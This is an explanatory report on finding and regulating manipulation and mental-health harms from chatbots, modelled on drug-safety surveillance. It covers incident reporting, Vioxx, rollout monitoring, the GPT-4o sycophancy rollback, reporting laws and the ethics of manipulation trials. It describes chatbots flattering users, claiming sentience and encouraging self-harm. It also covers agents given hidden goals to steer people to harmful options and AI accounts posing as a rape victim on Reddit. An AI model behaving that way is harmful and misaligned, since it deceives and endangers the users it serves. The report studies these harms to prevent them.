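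The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers found 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of them, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%.

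These results make it more plausible that the chatbots contributed, because the chatbots agreed with the delusions and added to them. But Moore and colleagues had no logs from similar people who came to no harm, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Flattery might be nearly as common in conversations that end well. Romantic messages may lengthen a conversation, or people may send them when they already want to keep talking. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

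A fairer comparison would match each harmed user with several unharmed users of similar age and hours of use, then check whether the chatbot had behaved differently with the harmed users. Drug researchers call this a case-control study. Only the companies have the logs needed, and Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymised data on adverse events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

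### Why an incident count rises

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's database for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

Many of the matches were repeats of the same story or general articles about the danger. Excluding them left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. In a search of the AI Incident Database, a similar collection, the number of matching entries rose from 2 to 12, while the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase in estimated harms came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own statistics on suicidal users.

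Even a clean count combines several things. In symbols,

R = E × h × s

where R is the number of reports, E is exposure (here, the number of risky conversations), h is the share of them that lead to harm and s is the number of reports per harm. R can rise because more people use chatbots, because chatbots become more dangerous or because journalists become more interested.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly grew by about 70%, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Neither trend comes close to explaining a nearly tenfold rise in matches, so most of that rise probably came from news coverage.

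These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every other company and count bad responses rather than injuries. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling. Their calculation is most useful as a warning against reading 8 and 77 as a trend in danger.

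### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI. The scheme already covers some AI. In a safety notice, *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, the MHRA asks health professionals to report incidents with software and AI that has a medical purpose. The agency's guidance for manufacturers lists therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as one possible source of serious incidents. An app sold to treat anxiety would therefore normally be covered, but a general-purpose chatbot might not be, even if someone had the same conversation with it.

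That gap affects many people. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It says that medical device rules may apply to some of these chatbots and not to others. It also announces a programme to work out how to evaluate AI for mental health, which the MHRA launched in November 2026 with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that advises the health service on treatments. Marshall's *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* (2026) reports that the MHRA also promised in October to simplify Yellow Card reporting and use AI to detect safety problems earlier.

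Simpler forms won't help if doctors never learn that a chatbot was involved. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that when a patient develops psychosis or mania, doctors should ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, including which chatbot the patient used, how often, whether at night, and whether it influenced any important decisions. Doctors would also need an agreed definition of a case. The popular label "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established, and people who have read about it may describe their own experience in its terms.

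A chatbot report would also need to identify the product, which is harder than for a drug with its name printed on the packet. Moore and colleagues could not determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used, even though they had the logs. If users report only "ChatGPT", a regulator can't tell whether a problem began with a particular update. The form could solve this by letting users attach an exported conversation that includes the model version and date, although many people would hesitate to send a regulator their private messages.

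### Harms that somebody notices

Reporting works best when an event is unusual and suggests its cause. The birth defects thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that doctors noticed them from individual births. The drugs in the heart-rhythm trial more than doubled the death rate, but detecting this required a control group, because a doctor who lost one patient after a heart attack had little reason to suspect the pills.

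A delusion that a chatbot is a god is more like the thalidomide cases, because the belief itself points to the chatbot. Successful manipulation usually leaves no such distinctive sign, and the person may never suspect it, as with most of the book buyers whose chatbot hid its sales pitch.

Other people sometimes notice problems that the user can't see. In the 185 accounts, the raters found a loss of insight (the person no longer recognised that something was wrong) in 60% of the second-hand accounts and 22% of the first-hand ones. This may be because relatives report worse cases, but a scheme that took reports only from users would probably still miss many of the people in most trouble.

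| Harm | Who might notice | Could reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A delusion about the chatbot | Family, friends, doctors | Yes |
| Self-harm or suicide after encouragement | Family, doctors, anyone who reads the log | Often, though the cause may remain uncertain |
| Emotional dependence | Family, sometimes the user | Mainly severe cases |
| Refusing a treatment that works | A doctor who asks why | Sometimes |
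| Losing savings on bad advice | The user or a bank, perhaps years later | Only if someone connects the loss with the chatbot |
| Buying a sponsored product | Hardly anyone | No |
| A small shift in political opinion | Nobody | No |

Better reporting could make the most difference for refused treatments and lost savings, because doctors and bank staff already talk to the people concerned and could ask where they got the idea. If 40 customers of different banks had moved their savings into the same obscure fund on a chatbot's advice, each might think they had made an ordinary mistake, but a regulator with all 40 reports would have good reason to investigate.

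## Surveillance after release

A regulator that waits for reports learns only about harms that somebody has noticed and connected with a product. So after approving a drug, regulators also look for harm themselves or make the company look. They can require further trials and search medical records for illnesses that are more common among people who take the drug. If they find a problem, they can change the label, restrict the drug's use or have it withdrawn.

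### Five years of Vioxx

Merck launched Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in the United States in 1999. Heart attacks are common at the age when many people have arthritis, so no single case pointed to the drug.

KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* describes how researchers led by David Graham, an FDA safety official, looked for the harm without waiting for doctors to suspect it. They examined the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 Celebrex, a rival painkiller. High doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death.

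Studies of records can mislead, because doctors may prescribe one drug to sicker patients than another. Randomised trials avoid this problem. One such trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and other clotting events with Vioxx than with a placebo, and BTW Media identifies it as the trigger for Merck's worldwide withdrawal of the drug on 30 September 2004. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* gives Graham's study part of the credit for the withdrawal.

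In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham gave the US Senate a conservative estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. The risks found in two of Merck's own trials raised the estimate to between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans. Of these, 30 to 40% probably died, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

HealthDay reports that a label change in 2002 drew attention to the drug's heart risk, especially at the 50 mg dose, but the drug stayed on sale for two more years. Merck's chief executive told senators that the results of the company's many studies had been at worst contradictory. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and required it to build a system for searching health records.

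### Four ways to monitor a chatbot

A chatbot developer could watch for harm in four ways, and each would miss something different.

| Method | What it can detect | Who holds the data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout with stopping rules | Sudden changes in what users and the model write | The developer | Slow harms, and anything the developer doesn't measure |
| A random group kept on the old model | Slow differences between the two models | The developer | Harms that both models cause |
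| Repeated surveys of consenting users | Changes in beliefs, spending and dependence | The developer or outside researchers | Rare harms, and people who stop answering |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | How often the model flatters or pressures people, and on which subjects | The developer | What people do after the conversation |

The illustrative protocol ends with a gradual rollout, from a random 1% of users to 10% and then nearly all. The developer should decide beforehand which results would stop it. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a normal week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. At the 1% stage, the developer could compare 100,000 people on the new model with a random group of the same size on the old one, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 0.20%. At the 10% stage,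 with a million people in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 0.17%. The first stage exposes fewer people to the new model, but it would probably miss a rise that small.

Developers tend to check the figures every day, which causes false alarms. If there is no real difference, a single check at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the developer checks five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Using a stricter level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

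A rollout stops being an experiment once everybody has the new model. To study harms that develop slowly, the developer could keep a random 1% of users on the old model for a year. Alternatively, it could give them the new model with one feature switched off, such as memory, to test that feature alone. The comparison becomes less sensitive if people kept on the old model also use other chatbots, because that makes the two groups' experiences more alike.

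Conversation records don't show what people believe or what they do with their money, so developers or outside researchers have to survey them. Under the assumptions used earlier for dose trials, detecting a 1-point difference in opinion takes about 9,800 answers per group without a first rating. If one person in ten answers, the developer has to invite 98,000 people per group. The survey should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since it may have harmed some of them. Outside researchers can run surveys without the company's help, but they can't decide who gets which model. They can compare answers before and after an update, though other events may also have changed people's opinions.

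Surveys could also help researchers connect what chatbot users read with what happened to them later. Graham's team could find both who took Vioxx and who had a heart attack in Kaiser's records. With a chatbot, the company has records of what its users read, but their banks have the records of whether they later lost their savings. Researchers could link the two sets of records for a sample of users who agreed to it.

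Privacy-preserving analysis lets a developer study conversations without staff reading them one by one. For example, a language model can summarise each conversation without identifying details and group similar summaries. Analysts then see only groups above a minimum size. Automatic classifiers can also count a particular behaviour. Anthropic used one to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the software developer Willison's weblog.

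Developers can use these figures to decide where to look first. The method is much weaker for rare harms, partly because a minimum group size can hide them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous kind of manipulation, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. A person would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find each real case, which defeats much of the method's purpose. And once developers use a classifier's score to decide which models stay in use, they need randomised audits to check that the score still predicts harm.

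### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

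The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had limited sycophancy.

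Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. Its automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that decided launches measured it. The company had to choose between its staff's doubts and its users' approval, and it launched the update.

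The rollout took about a day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that by then many people had complained, some of them about answers that supported delusions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

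A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake worse. The test measured whether people liked the new model, and a bigger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident that they did. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, how much people liked a model was also a poor guide to how attached they were to it. OpenAI would have needed a different endpoint, such as how often the model endorsed a user's bad plan.

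The flattery was also easier to catch because users could recognise a gushing answer as absurd and post it online. If the update had nudged people towards a worse pension fund, they would have had nothing so obvious to post, and a weekend of feedback might have looked normal.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy before release and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to try a model early. These volunteers could catch obvious faults, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, so they can't replace a random sample. OpenAI's account doesn't give the size or results of its A/B test, and it doesn't mention a stopping rule set in advance or a group kept on the old model. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many people the update harmed.

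### Cases from 2026

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is one of the closest cases from 2026, but unlike in the GPT-4o episode, the company stopped the model before the public had it, so nobody had to find the problem through surveillance.

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) covers reports that the company disclosed. "Unexpected or concerning" could describe many kinds of failure, so the number of incidents alone is not evidence about manipulation. Publishing such reports is still useful because other developers can check their own models for the same behaviour.

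Reversing an update can hurt people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study that found some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed the companion's personality. Restoring an old version also changes the personality that users have come to know. This is probably a minor problem if the update is reversed after five days and a larger one after a year, which is another reason to find faults early.

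### What developers have to report

American and European laws, mainly California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The law firm Wiley summarises the New York law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that sets reporting deadlines. Some US states also have laws on companion chatbots, such as California's SB 243.

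| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Is manipulation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury after a model's weights are stolen or altered, or after loss of control; a catastrophe; a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not named |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not named |
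| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Only if it leads to one of these harms |
| SB 243 (California) | No single incident; an annual count of referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | No |

California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, so a model that defrauded people on its own could qualify if the losses were large enough. The 200,000 bad purchases in the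 earlier example cost $100 million in total, a tenth of the threshold, and came from separate conversations rather than a single incident, so the developer would almost certainly not have to report them.

Members of the public can send reports to California too, but the state only has to review those from developers. The law exempts developers' reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that state officials can share these reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of the reports are unclear. The FDA, by contrast, runs a public database of adverse events that outside researchers can search for patterns.

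The EU Code's 15-day reporting deadline applies to serious harm to mental as well as physical health, so a developer that suspects its chatbot contributed to a user's psychosis may have to report a single case. Developers must also look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, and tell users where to report them. The first report must describe the harm and the events that led to it, and a later one must analyse the cause, including what the model wrote. The Commission issued a standard form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

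The Code requires developers to assess and monitor manipulation, but they must file a report only after one of the harms in the table occurs. If a developer found that its chatbot had moved millions of people towards one party, it would have to consider whether the risk was still acceptable. If nobody had died, fallen ill or lost property, it would have to report the finding only if there had been a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets that category narrowly, as large-scale and significant interference with those rights. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and not general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

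Amendments to the EU AI Act have also delayed the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU product rules will start in August 2028. The same amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office will also receive serious incident reports about those products.

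Laws on companion chatbots come closer to addressing the harms in the 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, but they mainly cover suicide and disclosure that the companion isn't human. SB 243 requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a similar protocol, as well as reminders during long conversations that the user is talking to a machine. A count of crisis referrals could show that many people in distress use a company's chatbot, but not whether the chatbot persuaded a lonely user to avoid friends or to buy a more expensive subscription.

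### Logs, rollback and copies

OpenAI's update lasted about five days and Vioxx about five years. Part of the difference is that a company can replace a model on its own computers without having to reach every user. But this saves little if the harm takes a long time to find. If the number of users and the risk per day stay constant, the total harm is

H = u × h × (D + R)

where u is the number of users, h is the expected harm per user per day, D is the number of days until somebody detects the problem and R is the number of days it takes to reverse it. If D is 3 days, cutting R from 30 days to 1 reduces the harm by 88%. If D is 300 days, the same cut reduces it by only 9%. Fast rollback is therefore a big advantage for conspicuous faults like flattery and a small one for slow manipulation.

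Fixing a system quickly can also destroy evidence. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to watch for. A chatbot developer could act quickly and still preserve the evidence by restoring the old version immediately and keeping a working copy of the faulty one, with its instructions and logs.

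Chatbots' other advantage over drugs is their detailed logs, but the developer decides who sees them. Graham's study was possible because Kaiser, not Merck, held the patients' records. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when drug regulation is too weak, and notes that the FDA's analysis of company data sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. Chatbots have no equivalent of doctors or insurers. A developer that doesn't check its logs for manipulation will have none to report, so it may appear safer than a rival that does.

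The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly fixes this. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. However, evaluators don't get access to users' conversations, so they can measure how the model behaves in tests but not how it has affected people. The Code also lists 11 examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback and watching public forums, but none is a randomised comparison.

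A regulator could require the developer to keep a random group of users on the old model while an outside body surveys both groups and analyses the results. The developer could no longer choose which findings to publish. The outside body would also need some independence from the regulator. In the Vioxx case, Senator Chuck Grassley accused FDA officials of having "silenced" Graham weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

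None of these powers reaches a model that people have already downloaded. Under the Code, signatories are to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the Commission's own power to order recalls from August 2026. A developer can take the file off its website and ask others to do the same, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Those copies keep working, whereas a batch of bad pills eventually runs out or expires. The developer also gets no logs from people who run their own copies, so it would have to rely on surveys and public forums to find out what the model was doing.

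The best time to monitor such a model is before its weights are public. The Code suggests holding back the download at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. A developer that offered the model only through its own website for six months could use logs, a control group and rollback during that time. It would have to set the length of this period with slow harms in mind, because a harm that took a year to appear would emerge after the weights were public, when the developer could no longer roll the model back.

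## Can people ethically be exposed to manipulation in a trial?

To find harm before release, researchers have to expose volunteers to it. A drug trial may help its patients, but a manipulation trial exposes people to a harmful influence only so that researchers can learn how harmful it is. Telling volunteers everything would protect them but could spoil the result. Someone who knows that a chatbot has been set up to sell them the worse of two pension funds will resist it, so the trial would no longer measure how the chatbot affects people who don't know.

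The closest medical counterpart to a manipulation trial is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these trials with social research that deliberately puts people at risk, such as surveys that show them conspiracy theories. Medical researchers use the lowest effective dose and keep treatment at hand. Online researchers often have less control over the exposure, and the main treatment they can offer is to explain the study to participants.

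Even survey questions can change what participants believe. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which 18 questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. Most of the effect disappeared when the questions also included another explanation. A persuasion trial asks its control group the same questions as its treatment group, so a carelessly written survey could mislead people who never talk to the manipulative model.

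### What volunteers have to know

Informed consent means people agree to take part after learning the purpose, procedures and risks, and can leave at any time. Under US rules, an ethics committee can waive some or all of these requirements if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research couldn't practicably be done without it. Researchers must also give people the missing information afterwards, where appropriate.

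Minimal risk is roughly the risk people face in daily life. A short chat about an invented supplement easily meets that standard, since people see worse advertising every day. But as ordinary chatbots become more manipulative, the standard would allow trials to expose volunteers to more manipulation. A committee could avoid this by comparing the trial's risks with those of a well-behaved chatbot instead of a typical one.

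In authorised deception, people agree in advance that researchers may hide something or mislead them. The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) came close to this, warning that "we will not describe all study details up front". Participants then discussed a fictional situation with an AI assistant and learned afterwards that it had a hidden incentive. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants knew that the answers came from AI, but not that some were deliberately false.

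Researchers can give participants a general warning and still measure persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, warned people that information in the study might not be accurate. A model that argued for a conspiracy theory still raised their belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. The study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell how much the warning reduced the effect.

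Equipoise is uncertainty among experts about which group in a trial will do better. It allows doctors to assign patients randomly without knowingly giving anyone worse care. A trial comparing a new chatbot with an old one can meet this condition if nobody knows which is more manipulative. Equipoise is absent when one chatbot is instructed to manipulate and the other is neutral, because the researchers expect the manipulative one to be worse for people. They have to justify that trial as they would a challenge trial, by keeping the harm small and showing that the knowledge is worth having and can't be obtained more safely.

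Akbulut and colleagues kept the harm small by using invented charities, funds and supplements and limiting the stakes to a few dollars. They never made the investment they had promised participants. In the debriefing, where researchers reveal what they hid and correct any false claims, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

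But inventing an organisation can distort the result. The team barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the fictitious charities. A quick search is a good defence against a false claim, so the experiment may overstate the model's influence on people who can check.

Researchers also have to watch for distress. Complaints are an unreliable sign of it, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, so researchers running a manipulation trial should ask participants about their mood, sleep and spending at fixed times.

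### An experiment with hidden goals

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers can learn under these protections. Each of the 233 participants worked through three invented cases, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case had a ready-made request from an imaginary user and four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful option might be a product with a low price but an expensive subscription, or taking all the blame for a quarrel.

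Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked for at least ten turns with one of three randomly assigned GPT-4o agents, and then rated the options again. The neutral agent was told to act in the user's interest. The second agent had a hidden goal. Its instructions gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

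| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional problems:** towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. For harmful changes in the purchase cases, its abstract gives 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden goal. A switch from one harmful option to another also counted as harmful, so some people in those rows ended up no worse than they began. Each group had only about 39 people, and one person's three answers are not independent. Even if each person counts only once, the differences in harmful changes between the neutral agent and the others remain statistically significant,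 but the smaller differences in moves towards the best response to an emotional problem do not.

The list of strategies made no clear difference to these choices. Few people noticed the hidden goal in the purchase cases. About 87% of those who talked with the second agent found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness. They told participants the study was about personalised AI help with decisions. Afterwards, they revealed its true purpose, explained the best option in each case and invited anyone who felt ill effects to contact them.

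Using an imaginary user protected participants, who didn't have to describe a real quarrel or spend their own money. But it also removed much of the danger the researchers wanted to study, because someone who rates self-blame as good advice for a stranger is not blaming themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden goal can change which advice people prefer, but weak evidence about what they would do when upset about a problem of their own.

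### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. The test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments from the team's AI accounts. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

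The researchers measured success in "deltas", which members award to comments that change or seriously challenge their view, so a delta doesn't prove that someone changed their mind. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters.

The forum banned AI comments. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

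Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that an ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee's decisions were not legally binding, that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible for the study.

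The team disclosed the experiment after it ended, and the moderators complained to the university, asking it to block publication. According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but refused to block the paper because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. After a public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

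The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that in such a case a committee should check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the lack of consent. People should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. The researchers also need permission from whoever looks after the community, in this case the moderators. Hurst thought the false trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, but admitted that a committee might not have foreseen it.

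In the experiment's defence, it tested persuasion in a place where people argue by choice, which a paid survey can't do. But researchers had other options. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting anything. That method can't show how members would respond, though Kalla's later field experiment measured eight weeks of covert persuasion in recruited participants. The researchers could also have argued against members' opinions without having an account pose as a rape victim.

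### Does debriefing undo the effect?

The best evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who measured belief a third time after correcting the model's false claims. Participants first read that the AI had probably misled them, then talked with a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim.

| Average change in belief, 0 to 100 scale | Model without safeguards | Standard model |
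|---|---|---|
| After the misleading conversation | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

(The last row doesn't exactly match the sum of the others because the researchers adjusted some figures for starting beliefs.)

On average, the correction more than reversed the effect. This is reassuring for short experiments about factual claims, but it doesn't show that debriefing works in every trial. The correction came almost immediately, and the researchers measured its effect straight away, so the false belief could return later. Some people may also have kept believing the theory, even though belief fell on average. The misleading conversations also raised belief in other conspiracy theories, but the third rating covered only the theory that people had discussed.

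A misleading argument built from true facts is also harder to correct. In another of their experiments, the model had to argue truthfully and still raised belief by 4.6 points. A debriefing that only lists false claims would leave much of that argument uncorrected.

For political opinions, the goal of a debriefing is unclear. Ending up 5.8 points below the starting point is harmless if the theory is false, but if the subject were a tax, the same drop would mean the second AI had pushed people towards the other side. Researchers could correct invented statistics and show the best arguments on both sides, but they couldn't tell people which opinion to return to.

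Participants who drop out after the misleading conversation may never see the correction, so researchers should send it to them separately. In a trial that lasts months, researchers should also correct serious falsehoods as they arise, since a participant might act on one long before the debriefing.

### The price of caution

Safe experiments rely on stand-in tasks, such as choosing between invented supplements instead of real treatments, and results on these tasks don't always predict real outcomes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which discusses tests of whether AI helps people cause harm. They suggest checking whether a task predicts results on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, before using it to draw conclusions about more dangerous ones.

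That would be better than assuming a stand-in works, but 0.25 is a low bar for a release decision. In Schultzberg's worked example, a surrogate with an R² of 0.3 settled only 3% of cases. A task that predicts results on another safe task also may not predict severe harm.

Removing deception from a trial can make it less realistic. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) studied fraudulent emails written by AI. Participants knew that the messages were simulated, and the researchers never sent any to real inboxes. This kept the risk minimal, but people may judge an email differently when they know it can't hurt them.

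Caution also determines which topics researchers study. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the areas they left for future work. Many of the people in the Human Line Project's accounts came to harm in similar settings.

### Minors and people with mental illness

The case for excluding minors and people with a mental illness is strongest when the trial involves deception. A 14-year-old may not understand the risks well enough to consent, and a parent's permission doesn't make the child better at resisting pressure. A person with paranoid delusions might take the debriefing as proof of a plot. Neither is likely to benefit from being manipulated, and the harm could outlast the trial.

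But both groups already use chatbots, and a trial without them can miss harms that only they suffer. If every trial excludes them, they first use a new model after release, when no researcher is watching or will debrief them. Medicine has had the same problem with children, whom doctors have often had to treat with drugs tested only in adults.

A diagnosis is a crude way to decide who is at risk. Sen and colleagues recommend identifying the circumstances that make someone vulnerable in a particular study. A person with well-controlled depression may be at no special risk when choosing a book, but a healthy adult who has just lost a job may be at considerable risk when a chatbot offers a loan.

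Researchers could include some teenagers and patients without exposing them to deliberate manipulation. Teenagers could help test whether a warning is clear, if they and a parent agree. Patients could join through a clinic that knows them and can step in if they get worse. Assigning either group to a chatbot instructed to deceive them would be much harder to justify, even if leaving them out gave a regulator less evidence.

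### Learning without adding harm

Researchers can study harm that is already happening. Moore and colleagues used chat logs to examine how chatbots had responded to delusions, without having to expose vulnerable people to harm. But researchers can't tell from logs alone what would have happened with a different chatbot.

Observation also raises ethical questions. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper after complaints from the community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned ethics review or a related term. Private chatbot conversations need stronger protection than public posts, so researchers should ask users to donate them and remove details about other people.

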